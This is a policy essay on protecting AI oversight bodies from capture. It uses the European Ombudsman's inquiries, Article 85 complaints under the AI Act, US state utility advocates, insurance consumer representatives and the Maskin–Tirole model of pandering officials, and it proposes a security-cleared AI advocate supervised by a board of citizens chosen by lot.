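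The European Ombudsman investigates the EU's own institutions. One complaint that went through nearly every stage of the process came from a journalist who had asked the European Commission for a report on the risks created by the social media platform X. EU law requires large platforms to write such reports. The Commission refused, arguing that disclosure could harm X's commercial interests and an investigation into the company. The journalist had now approached the institution first, as complainants must, and could go to the Ombudsman. The office then checks that a complaint concerns administration by an EU body, since it can't deal with national authorities or the merits of legislation.

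The office opened an inquiry in September 2024. Its staff can question officials and inspect files during an inquiry, and they often propose a solution. Teresa Anjinho, who became Ombudsman in February 2025, found maladministration because the Commission had presumed, without examining the report, that it should stay secret. She recommended that officials assess the document and release as much as possible. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, the Commission did not follow the recommendation, and Anjinho closed the case with a statement of regret on 7 May 2026, twenty months after the inquiry opened. By then, X had published a redacted version itself.

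Few of the European Ombudsman's inquiries end in a finding of maladministration. According to the European Parliament's *Report on the annual report on the activities of the European Ombudsman*, institutions settled the matter in 61.1% of the inquiries that the office closed in 2024, and the Ombudsman found maladministration in 8.0%.

Most complaints don't lead to an inquiry. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* counts 3,490 new complaints, 2,249 of them outside the office's mandate, and 492 new inquiries. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who investigates councils and care providers, had nearly 18,000 complaints and enquiries in the year to March 2024.

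The English ombudsman also secures compliance more often. Councils and care providers carry out more than 99% of its recommendations, while EU institutions responded positively to 72% of the European Ombudsman's proposals in cases closed in 2024. They accepted 89% of proposed solutions and 78% of suggestions for improvement. Because the overall rate is below both of these, they must have accepted formal recommendations much less often.

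Much of the difference probably comes from what the two offices ask for. A council may have to apologise, pay a family a few hundred pounds or reassess a child's needs. The European Ombudsman often asks the Commission to give up secrecy or change how it makes decisions. Someone trying to protect an AI oversight body would make requests like the European Ombudsman's, so the 72% is the better guide, though it may be too optimistic.

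Ombudsmen's powers vary. The European Ombudsman can open an inquiry without a complaint, while Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman needs one. Many ombudsmen can read files that the public can't see. If an institution refuses a recommendation, the European Ombudsman can send a special report to the European Parliament. Parliament can then hold hearings and put political pressure on the institution, but can't overrule it.

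A few ombudsmen can give binding orders. South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the orders of the country's ombudsman, the Public Protector, stand unless a court sets them aside. The ruling forced President Jacob Zuma to repay some of the public money spent on his private home. But this power can also threaten other independent institutions. In 2017 a new Public Protector, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, ordered a parliamentary committee to start changing the constitution to give the central bank a different mandate. A court overturned the order within two months.

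### Can an ombudsman protect AI oversight from capture?

The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, so the European Ombudsman can investigate its conduct. Most of the Ombudsman's recent AI cases concern the Commission's relations with industry.

The largest was about technical standards. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and the Commission has asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, so the people who write the standards have a large say in what the law requires. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 members of the committee writing the standards represented companies or consultancies, while 9% came from civil society (Euronews, 2025).

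A non-governmental organisation complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the standards bodies do not publish the minutes of their meetings and need not disclose who takes part. The Commission answered Ombudsman Anjinho's questions in February 2026 and let her staff inspect documents, including some from the standards bodies. That April, she wrote to the Commission's president to request a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

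Anjinho decided on 25 November 2026 that there had been no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) explains that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the content of standards before approving them. Anjinho also suggested ways the Commission could encourage more transparency.

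The decision offers some reassurance about industry capture, because an outsider read papers the public can't see and found real supervision. But Anjinho judged the Commission's procedures, not whether the standards would make AI safe. A committee could follow good procedures and still write weak standards.

Two other complaints concerned the Commission's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. In 2025 campaign groups prepared a complaint that consultancies helping to draft the code had conflicts of interest (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). The second came from a Member of the European Parliament who thought the code might require less of developers than the Act does, for example in reporting energy use. Anjinho opened an inquiry into this second complaint on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible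 discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). She closed it in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

The case closest to capture involves Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, whom the Commission appointed as its special envoy for industrial AI. In June 2026 four campaign groups wrote to the Commission about possible conflicts of interest. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, lists the groups' concerns, including Snabe's seat on the board of a company that supplies power to data centres. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026) reports the Commission's answer, which was that Snabe was to suspend work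 on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until the appointment ends in March 2027.

The Commission did not reply to the groups' letter. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September and asked the Commission to reply, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). The Ombudsman's case page, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), also lists the handling of conflicts of interest as an issue, so the case may go beyond the unanswered letter.

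None of these inquiries has so far led to an official's removal or a rule change. The Commission concedes more readily on procedure. Anjinho found in 2025 that the Commission had rushed out several legislative proposals, none of them about AI, without following its own rules on consultation and evidence. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the Commission accepted the need to record and explain such departures in future. Those records would also make capture easier to prove.

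An ombudsman can do little about underfunding, because it can only recommend a larger budget. The right to complain also probably doesn't give ordinary citizens much of a stake. The complaints about AI rules came from campaign groups and a legislator, who were already following the Commission closely. The right was useful to them, but it did not give a new group of people a stake in oversight.

### Complaints under Article 85 of the AI Act

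Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, usually a national regulator that checks products on sale. Complainants don't have to show that they were harmed, so they avoid the standing requirement that defeats many American plaintiffs.

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act requires the authority only to take the complaint into account and deal with it under its own procedures. The authority doesn't have to open an investigation, meet a deadline or explain why it took no action, and the article gives the complainant no compensation. People who complain under the EU's data protection law are in a much stronger position, because they can go to court if the authority hasn't told them about the progress or outcome of their complaint within three months.

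The right to complain is weakest for the most powerful models. Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and Article 89 gives only businesses that build products on these models a formal right to complain about the developers. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Anyone else can write to the AI Office and, if it ignores them, complain to the European Ombudsman, who often deals with institutions that fail to reply. That might get them an answer, but it wouldn't force the AI Office to test anything.

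### What protects the ombudsman?

An ombudsman's office that criticises a government can also lose staff or cease to exist. The offices below differ in whether members of the public brought them complaints.

| Office | Complaints from the public | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner for future generations | Not its main work | Post left empty from 2006, abolished in 2010 |
| Hungary's commissioner for future generations | Yes, mostly about the environment | Merged into a general office in 2012 |
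| Wales's commissioner for future generations | Does not take up individual cases | Survives |
| US Homeland Security's civil rights office | About 3,000 a year | Lost 80% of its staff in 2025 |
| US immigration detention ombudsman | About 11,000 a year | Lost 96% of its staff in 2025, closure announced in 2026 |

Commissioners for future generations are officials who defend the interests of people too young to vote or not yet born. Israel's parliament created such a post in 2001. The commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills, and he sometimes delayed them by asking for time to study them. Many legislators came to think the office cost too much and interfered too often. Few voters had any reason to notice when Shoham's term ended in 2006 and the legislators appointed no successor.

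Hungary's commissioner for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008 and investigated complaints about matters such as pollution and building on green land. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution that replaced the country's separate ombudsmen with one. Responsibility for future generations passed to a deputy, who could propose investigations but not order them. The people who had used Fülöp's office could not prevent this. The same changes cut short the data protection commissioner's term. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law, which requires an independent data protection authority but not a commissioner for future generations.

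Wales has had a future generations commissioner since 2016, under a 2015 act. The commissioner examines how public bodies plan for the long term, and those bodies must publish a response to any recommendations. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a £1.4 billion motorway that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed, though it also cited the cost. The office has survived without complainants to defend it. But it had an easier time than its Hungarian counterpart because Labour, which created it, led every Welsh government during the office's first ten years.

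The American offices were a harder test because Congress had created them by law and thousands of people used them. On 21 March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security told nearly all employees of its civil rights office and two ombudsman offices that it was abolishing their jobs. *Denouncing Into the Void* (Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan, 2026) traces what followed. The account comes from two advocacy groups, one of which had filed many complaints itself, but it relies heavily on court filings and sworn testimony. By December the civil rights office had shrunk from 147 staff to about 30, most of them contractors, and the detention ombudsman's office from 118 to five.

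Complaints to the detention ombudsman fell from 12,664 in the 2023 fiscal year to 280 in the nine months after the cuts, a drop of about 97% in the yearly rate. Detainees still had problems, but the ombudsman's caseworkers no longer visited detention centres to collect complaints, and people could complain only through an English-language web form. They used the form at least as often as before, since it had brought in only 282 complaints in 2023. Almost all the other complaints that year had depended on staff whom the government later dismissed.

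Heavy use may even have made these offices a target. A department spokeswoman said that they had "obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles". The people they helped had very little power to defend the offices. Most could not vote, and the department later stopped opening investigations for complainants who had left immigration custody, including those it had deported.

Organisations that had used the offices on these people's behalf did have the means to challenge the closures, and three of them sued. Public Citizen, which represents them, reports in *Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights v. DHS* that in May 2025 a judge declined to stop more than 300 dismissals but ordered the department to announce that the offices remained open. In *DHS Reverses Decision to Abolish Three Key Civil Rights Offices*, Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights welcomed the notices as a reversal. The offices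 continued to exist legally, but most of their staff still left. In January 2026 the plaintiffs asked for a final ruling that closing the offices was unlawful and an order that the department perform the offices' duties.

In May the department announced that it was closing the detention ombudsman's office after all. *Trump Administration to Close Watchdog Office for Federal Immigration Detention Abuses* (Singh, 2026) quotes the department's explanation that Congress had shut the office through a new spending law. *DHS shuts down the Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman* (The Standing, 2026) counters that the law did not require the closure.

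Complainants did not save the Hungarian or American offices, although some of the Americans became plaintiffs in a lawsuit. An office's survival seems to depend more on having a legal foundation that the government can't easily change. The EU treaties establish the European Ombudsman, whom the European Parliament elects and only the Court of Justice can dismiss. The Commission can reject Anjinho's recommendations but can't dismiss her staff, whereas the investigators in the American offices worked for the department they were investigating.

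### Failures that leave no complainant

People complain about harm they can see. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system knows about the refusal and may suspect the system. But if an oversight body skips testing whether a model can help make biological weapons, or a manager removes an alarming result from a report, nobody outside may find out until the model has caused a disaster. An ombudsman who relied on complaints could therefore spend years on loans and chatbots while the most important tests went undone.

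Chatbots have made this problem worse by sending people to the wrong place. The European Ombudsman attributes part of a 54% rise in complaints in 2025 to people who learned about the office from AI tools. Inadmissible complaints rose by 86%, and they were often inadmissible because the complainant had not first contacted the right institution. The office has about 75 staff, and redirecting people leaves them less time for inquiries. In October the office began answering emailed complaints with a standard message that directs people to its online form. The share of complaints outside the mandate fell from about 67% in the first ten months of the year to 47% in the last two.

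Supporters of ombudsmen reply that a good one doesn't have to wait for a victim to complain. Anjinho's first inquiry on her own initiative examined how 15 EU agencies handled 54 cases of senior people moving to outside jobs. Only four of the agencies checked whether former staff obeyed the restrictions on their new work. An ordinary citizen could hardly have discovered this. On 3 December 2026 she opened another such inquiry, into how the Commission handles complaints about breaches of EU law (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission's handling of infringement complaints*, 2026).

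An ombudsman for AI oversight could use the same power to pick a few model evaluations each year and compare the testers' drafts with the published reports. The investigators would not need much expertise in biology or hacking, because they would be checking whether the test took place, who changed the findings and what reasons were recorded. But they would need security clearance, and would miss most problems if they could examine only a few cases. The European Ombudsman opened just one broad strategic inquiry in 2025, alongside hundreds of inquiries into complaints.

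Employees can tell an ombudsman where to look. Much of what outsiders know about the investigations abandoned at Homeland Security comes from former staff, including the fact that the civil rights office had about 25 open cases of alleged sexual abuse when staff were dismissed. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act that they learn about through their work.

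Those protections mainly help employees of AI companies. A government tester whose manager has softened a finding also needs someone outside the agency to tell. American federal employees can go to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against whistleblowers, but Trump dismissed its head in February 2025 and an appeals court let the dismissal take effect. Testers would have more reason to trust an ombudsman whom only the legislature can appoint or remove.

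## Public advocates with a seat in the regulator's proceedings

Unlike an ombudsman, a public advocate takes part before the regulator decides and argues for one side. Stein (2012) points out in *Perilous Proxies* that an advocate can also contest a decision in the regulator's own proceedings or on appeal. Most American states have an advocate for electricity customers, and there are decades of evidence on what these offices achieve.

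### A regulator, a company and a third player

The main theory of public advocates comes from Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist. Their article *Tripartism* (1991) begins by noting that regulators often get better results when they deal with the same companies for years and can relax a rule in return for good behaviour. But this closeness also makes regulators easier for companies to win over or bribe.

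*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) cites a study of 96 Australian regulators. Agencies were more cooperative with the companies they regulated if they oversaw few companies, dealt with a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors and hired many inspectors from that industry. An AI testing centre is likely to have all of these features. The usual precaution is to rotate inspectors, which is hard when so few people know how to test a leading model.

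Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate the problem with an example from the political scientist John Scholz. Each year a factory can cut its sulphur pollution in good faith or evade the rules, and the regulator can be flexible about technicalities or enforce every rule. The table shows how much sulphur the factory removes, and what it costs the factory, for each combination of choices.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
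|---|---|---|
| **Factory acts in good faith** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Factory evades the rules** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the two sides met only once, the factory would save $1 million by evading and the regulator would remove 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other side did. The result would be 75 tons removed for $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons for $2 million.

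The regulator and the factory can cooperate because they meet every year. The regulator can be flexible until the factory cheats and strict from then on. Cheating saves the factory $1 million in the first year and costs it an extra $1 million in every later year, so the factory loses by cheating if it values a dollar next year at more than 50 cents today.

The threat works only if the regulator is willing to carry it out. Ayres and Braithwaite treat capture as the weight a regulator gives to the company's interests. If removing 25 tons of sulphur is worth $1 million to the public, punishing a factory that cheats gains the public $1 million and costs the factory $2 million. A regulator that puts more than a third of the weight on the factory's interests will let it cheat, and sulphur removal will fall from 100 tons to 50.

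Some sympathy for the company can be useful, because it stops a regulator from demanding expensive equipment from a factory that has already found a cheaper way to clean up. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", though it isn't capture in the usual sense because the public doesn't lose. But in this example, once the regulator gives the factory's interests a third of the weight, it stops both harassing honest factories and punishing cheats, so sympathy alone can't bring the benefit without the harm.

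One proposed solution is to give a public interest group three rights. The group can see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations with the company, and take the company to court on the same terms as the regulator. If the regulator ignores a company's cheating, the group can prosecute the company.

A company that wants to cheat must now win over the group as well as the regulator. Suppose cheating saves the company $1 million a year compared with acting in good faith, and winning over the regulator or any one group costs $400,000 a year. Cheating still pays if there is one group, because the total cost is $800,000, but a second group raises the cost to $1.2 million, which is more than the company saves. Some campaigners also can't be bribed. Ayres and Braithwaite ask what company would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner.

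### Captured and overzealous advocates

Companies can capture a public interest group too, and its leaders may care more about a political career than about its members. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on rivals to prevent this. Members who discover that their leaders have become too lenient with companies can vote them out or start another group.

Rivals don't have to attend every meeting for this to work. In the early 1980s Australia's federation of consumer organisations, which one of the two men led, sat on only about 50 technical standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew the federation might still turn up.

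An overzealous group would demand that a factory already acting in good faith remove 125 tons, and the factory might then stop cooperating. The group's leaders might do this because a dramatic fight may attract more members than a quiet settlement. Ayres and Braithwaite blame much of this behaviour on secrecy. A group that can't tell whether the factory is cheating will expect strict enforcement to remove 25 more tons either way, so it always asks for strict enforcement. If it had full information, it could reward good behaviour.

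There is little evidence on whether they are right. Scholz studied workplace safety in 34 states and found that enforcement prevented fewer injuries where workers complained more to the regulator. But bad enforcement may have caused the complaints, and a right to complain is much weaker than a seat in the negotiations.

Even an advocate who asks for too much can bring the result closer to what the law requires. Suppose the law requires 100 tons, the company offers 60, and the regulator settles halfway, at 80. If an advocate demands 120 and the regulator averages the three figures, the result is about 93. The advocate would have to demand more than 200 tons to leave the result further from 100 than it was without an advocate.

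Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as "purely theoretical". The article *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that they don't take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough and doubts that their reforms would make regulation serve the public better.

### How advocates get their money

American electricity companies have traditionally been local monopolies, so a state commission sets their prices. In a rate review, the company reports its costs and asks for a certain return on its shareholders' money, and a higher return raises customers' bills.

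Since the early 1970s, 33 states have created publicly funded advocates to argue against the companies in these reviews. Some are funded from general taxes and others by a levy on utilities, which customers ultimately pay. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, report that the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009. The advocate receives all the evidence the company files, presents its own witnesses and can appeal to the courts. The commission can't simply ignore the advocate's evidence, because a court may overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the record.

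Illinois has a citizens' utility board, a type of organisation that Nader promoted. State law created the board, but households join voluntarily, pay for its work and elect its directors. In 2006 the electricity company Commonwealth Edison asked the state commission for a return of 11%. The board hired an expert who argued for much less. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%, and the commission allowed 10.045%.

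Households that don't join a citizens' utility board still get the lower prices it wins, so Olson's theory predicts that few will pay. Wisconsin, which created the first board in 1979, made joining easy by letting the board put leaflets in utility bill envelopes.

The US Supreme Court ruled out this method in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986). The company had been sending customers its own newsletter with their bills. California's commission decided that the spare space in the envelope belonged to the customers, and let a consumer group use it four times a year to raise money. The Court held, by five votes to three, that this violated the company's freedom of speech by forcing it to help spread views it opposed. Illinois later let its board put leaflets in large mailings from state agencies instead.

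The Court's main opinion suggested that a state could pay consumer groups' costs, which California was already doing. A group that wants compensation for taking part in a case there must tell the commission early on and show that covering its own costs would cause significant financial hardship. After the decision, it submits a bill for its lawyers and experts. If the commission finds that the group made a "substantial contribution", the utility pays and recovers the money from its customers.

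This system lets several groups compete to represent the public, as Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. But a group has to work for months or years without knowing whether it will be paid, and the commission it criticises decides how much its work was worth.

### Why legislatures create advocates

Politicians seem most willing to create an advocate when they expect to lose power. In *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) studied 46 states between 1970 and 1995, 31 of which created an advocate. They estimated each government's prospects of staying in power from how long and how firmly its party had held office. Where Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governorship, the chance of creating an advocate in a given year was about 20% when their hold on power looked weakest and under 1% when it looked strongest.

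Holburn and Vanden Bergh argue that insecure governments created advocates to protect their policies from their successors. The effect was especially strong for advocates that represented households, and did not appear for those that also represented industrial customers, who organise more easily. Farhang's finding about Congress and private lawsuits is consistent with this argument. The estimates rest on only 31 new laws, and a party's history is a rough guide to what its politicians expected.

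By 2013 Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its public advocate's office, and several had strengthened theirs. But an office can survive and still lose money and powers. In 2011 Ohio's legislature sharply cut its advocate's budget and barred the office from running a call centre for customers.

### What advocates change

Fremeth and colleagues measured the effect of advocates on prices by analysing 1,349 rate reviews of 186 electricity companies between 1980 and 2007. They largely compared each state before and after it created an advocate. Commissions allowed returns 0.45 percentage points lower when there was an advocate, against an average of 13.5%. This reduced the average company's yearly operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%, and the average household's yearly bill by $6.12. Companies also asked for fewer reviews, probably because they expected to do worse.

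States that created advocates may have been turning against the companies anyway. Fremeth and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the presence of a state ombudsman to predict which states would have an advocate, and the estimated effect rose to 0.83 points. But they chose ombudsmen because states with them probably favour consumers more. That attitude could lower returns even without an advocate, so the smaller estimate is probably safer to rely on.

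Advocates may have done more to move costs from households to businesses than to reduce regulated companies' profits. Fremeth and colleagues estimate that this shift saved the average household another $42 a year, though they warn that the figure depends on just three states. Customers' interests can conflict, so an advocate doesn't simply represent the public against the company. In Ontario, which had no public advocate in 2016, large industrial and commercial customers dominated the consumer side, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016). An advocate for "AI users" might likewise end up speaking for the banks and software firms that buy the most AI services.

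Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* argues that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". A difference of half a percentage point suggests that most commissions without an advocate were not captured as badly as this implies, or that advocates solve only a small part of the problem. Companies also have other ways to gain influence. Van Orden (2022) found that utilities got better results after a change in the law let some of them make campaign contributions.

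Ohio had employed a consumer advocate for more than 40 years when a major utility scandal began there. In 2021 the electricity company FirstEnergy admitted that it had paid $4.3 million to a company controlled by a man who was about to become chairman of the state utility commission. It had also secretly funded a political group controlled by the speaker of the state house, who pushed through a subsidy of more than $1 billion for nuclear plants. The advocate could read everything FirstEnergy filed with the commission, but the bribes weren't in those filings. Federal investigators exposed them.

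### Consumer representatives in insurance

Insurance regulators offer a cheaper form of representation. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators write model rules, picks people from consumer groups to speak at its meetings and pays the expenses of those who need help. ThinkAdvisor's *LTCI Watch* (2015) notes that representatives can refuse the money to stay independent.

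In 2009 the programme's budget was $120,000, which one of the representatives, Birny Birnbaum, called less than a single industry lobbyist's salary (PropertyCasualty360, *Consumer Rep Complains He's Outgunned by Insurers*, 2009). He estimated that over a thousand people represented the industry at the association's meetings (PropertyCasualty360, *A Seat at the Table*, 2010). Another representative, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz, said most of the consumer representatives had other jobs and could do little between meetings.

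Schwarcz later compared such programmes with government advocates in *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (2014). *The Possibility of Preventing Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) summarises his conclusion that several programmes have considerable potential and that the two most successful types might work best together. Schwarcz knew the system from the inside, but also had a personal interest in its success.

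The insurance representatives' record on secrecy is the most relevant to AI. In testimony to the US Senate, Schwarcz (2011) said the regulators had only recently begun work on disclosure for home and car insurance, after years of pressure from consumers, and had refused to publish data on how individual insurers treated their customers. The representatives could speak at meetings but couldn't make the regulators release anything.

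### What is different about AI

In a rate review, an advocate can examine evidence and appeal the decision. The American AI testing centre holds no hearings and issues no binding decisions, and developers, who cooperate with it voluntarily, could stop if they had to let in a critic. Congress would have to require tests and make the regulator give reasons for its conclusions before an advocate could play a similar role in AI oversight.

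Much of the evidence would also be secret. Utilities can keep some commercial information out of the public record, but a report on how a model helps people make a biological weapon could be dangerous to release at all. Anyone who read it would need a security clearance, and the executive branch decides who gets one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that an employment appeals board could not review the reasons for refusing one. In March 2025, President Trump withdrew clearances from several political opponents and lawyers. A president who couldn't abolish an AI advocate's office might still be able to keep its staff from seeing the evidence by denying them clearances.

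Experts are also scarce. A utility advocate can hire a financial analyst to challenge a company's figures, but many of the people who can test a leading AI model work for its developer or want to. Fifteen specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $6 million a year, more than half the testing centre's budget. The advocate could save money by checking the regulator's tests instead of repeating them.

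People also get no monthly bill for AI risk, and rising bills helped lead states to create utility advocates. Holburn and Vanden Bergh estimate that the oil price rise of 1974 made a state two and a half times as likely to create an advocate that year. Without rising bills, it might take a serious accident to get an AI advocate created. Once the office existed, the lack of a bill would matter little to its daily work, since utility advocates do their job even though hardly any household notices a saving of $6.12 a year.

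### An advocate with security clearance

Courts already use lawyers with security clearances when they can't share evidence openly. Britain's special advocates represent people in secret national security hearings, but generally can't discuss the case with them after seeing the secret evidence. Since 2015, the American court that approves surveillance of foreign spies has had to keep a list of at least five outsiders who can argue before it, and it normally appoints one when a case raises an important new legal question. These outsiders can't appeal the court's decisions.

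An AI advocate could have more power than either, if Congress gave it the rights that Ayres and Braithwaite propose:

1. When a developer submits a model, the advocate's staff see the test plan, the raw results and every draft of the report.
2. They can ask for another test, and the regulator must either run it or explain in writing why not.
3. If the regulator finds a serious danger and does nothing, they can ask a judge with access to secret evidence to order a decision.
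4. They publish their objections by a fixed date, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A judge settles any dispute about what to leave out.
5. The congressional intelligence committees receive the full version.

An advocate that could see the regulator's drafts would know if someone had softened a finding, which would help against industry capture and political takeover. With access to the test results, the advocate could also be lenient with a developer that had fixed a fault quickly. An overzealous advocate would do limited damage, because it could demand reasons but could not block a release by itself. The advocate could do little about a shortage of funds, except report which tests the regulator had skipped because of it.

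A levy on developers could pay for the office, since $1 million from each of six companies would cover the fifteen specialists. Detecting capture is a harder problem than funding. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on members and rival groups to notice when an advocate has been captured, but nobody outside the proceedings could tell whether this advocate had missed a danger or agreed to ignore it.

### A board chosen by lot

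Ordinary citizens, chosen by lot like a jury, could supervise the advocate. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that because AI will affect everyone, everyone should have a part in governing it. It recommends giving citizens some decision-making power, for example through citizens' assemblies.

The board could have 24 paid members who each serve for a year. They could decide which dangers the advocate should look into first, read its objections alongside the regulator's replies, and dismiss a head advocate who had stopped objecting. A company would find it hard to win over members whose names nobody knew in advance and who would soon leave. The regulator also wouldn't have the power that the insurance commissioners have to choose their own critics.

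The board's members might not all need security clearances. Jurors in American criminal trials that involve classified evidence serve without clearances, and the judge tells them to keep what they hear secret. The board could usually work from summaries, because it would be judging whether the advocate had done its job rather than whether a model was safe.

Stein's research gives some support for tying a federal advocate closely to the public. Independence helped state advocates but seemed to hinder federal ones, which did better when they were accountable to consumers. But only a few federal advocates have existed, and those of the 1970s didn't last long.

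Choosing people by lot has weaknesses too. Most people invited to a citizens' assembly decline, so organisers have to correct for age, education and region, and those who accept may still be unusually interested in politics. Board members who know little about AI would depend on whoever briefed them. If the advocate's staff did the briefing, the board might see only the advocate's successes, so it would need a small staff of its own.

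The board would also give very few people a personal role. With 24 places a year, an American adult's chance of serving would be about one in 11 million. A footnote in *Tripartism* mentions a way to include everyone, proposed by the political scientist Philippe Schmitter. Each citizen would give a voucher to a group of their choice, and the government would pay the group the voucher's value. The most popular group could then take the public's seat. If 260 million adults each had a $1 voucher and one in twenty used it, the groups would share $13 million, more than the testing centre's budget. But the groups would have to compete for people's attention to get the money, which might favour those with the most alarming messages.

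## Populist distortion and expert judgement about AI risk

An AI oversight body that depended on public support might be tempted to spread alarm, as might groups competing for citizens' vouchers. Alaska's legislators have usually raised dividends in election years, Chilean workers emptied their pension accounts, and neighbours in California have used environmental lawsuits to stop housing. Premise 5 is that people with a stake can put pressure on an oversight body without distorting its judgement. Whether they can depends largely on how soon they find out if the body judged well.

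### Distortion and correction

Populist distortion shifts an institution's decisions towards what is popular or visible now and away from what its mission requires. But voters are entitled to change the mission, and to object when officials neglect it. They can legitimately correct an institution's decisions by openly changing the law or showing officials evidence they overlooked, whereas populist distortion changes decisions even though the law and the evidence are the same.

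Germany's exit from nuclear power was a correction, though it looks like distortion. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, large crowds marched against nuclear power. In May the government's Reactor Safety Commission reported that German reactors were better protected against flooding and power cuts than Fukushima's. Parliament still voted by 513 to 79 to close them all by the end of 2022. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that replacing the lost electricity, mostly with coal power, caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The decision may have been a bad one, but elected legislators made it in public, and the safety experts did not alter their findings to suit the crowds.

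The American approval of the drug eteplirsen in 2016 looks like a correction but is closer to a distortion. Eteplirsen treats a muscle-wasting disease that kills young men, and its main study had 12 patients. The law requires substantial evidence that a drug works, and reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and most of its outside advisers thought the company had not supplied it. Patients and their families filled the advisers' meeting to plead for the drug, and a senior official later overruled the reviewers. The families had a strong argument, since they would bear the risk themselves, but nobody had changed the standard of evidence. The official maintained that the data met a looser test for urgent cases, so people still disagree about whether the approval was a distortion or a correction.

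### Why a well-informed official might do the wrong thing

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models an official who makes one decision in each of two terms. The official knows which answer is right for the public, but voters have only a hunch, which is right with a probability *p* of at least one half. The official shares the public's aims with probability *π* and otherwise prefers the wrong answer, perhaps as a favour to an interest group.

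An insulated official is guaranteed both terms, while an elected official must face the voters after the first. If elected officials care more about keeping the post than about making the choice they prefer, and voters won't learn whether the choice was right before they vote, officials pick the popular option even when it is wrong. Good and bad officials then behave alike, so the election doesn't help voters tell them apart. In the second term, officials do what they like because they don't face another election.

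Suppose an AI testing body must choose each term between focusing on companion chatbots, which worry many voters, and testing whether models help people make biological weapons. The voters' hunch is right 60% of the time. The table gives the expected number of right decisions out of two, first when 80% of officials share the public's aims and then when industry capture has reduced that share to 55%.

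| Who decides | Formula | 80% share the public's aims | 55% share the public's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters directly | 2*p* | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Insulated official | 2*π* | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Elected official who panders | *p* + *π* | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| Elected official, when voters soon learn the result | 1 + *π* | 1.8 | 1.55 |

An insulated official does better than one who panders as long as the probability that officials share the public's aims (*π*) is higher than the probability that the voters' hunch is right (*p*). Once capture pushes *π* below *p*, insulation protects captured officials, and the public would do better to decide for itself. Pandering is never the best choice, because its result always lies halfway between those in the first two rows.

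Quick feedback changes the ranking because an official who expects voters to discover the truth before the election has to choose well to keep the post. If the post is worth one and a half times as much to the official as making the preferred choice, universal pandering can't last once voters have more than a one-in-six chance of learning the result in time, and above two in three, even officials with bad aims make the right choice in their first term. Between those thresholds, some officials with bad aims still pander, but this helps the public because their own preference would have been worse.

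Maskin and Tirole conclude that insulated officials serve the public better when voters know little about the question, research is expensive and results are slow to appear. Insulation also helps when a majority might seriously harm a minority. Elected officials do better when voters soon see the results. They should also make the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, because an official who cares about their legacy is less likely to pander on those.

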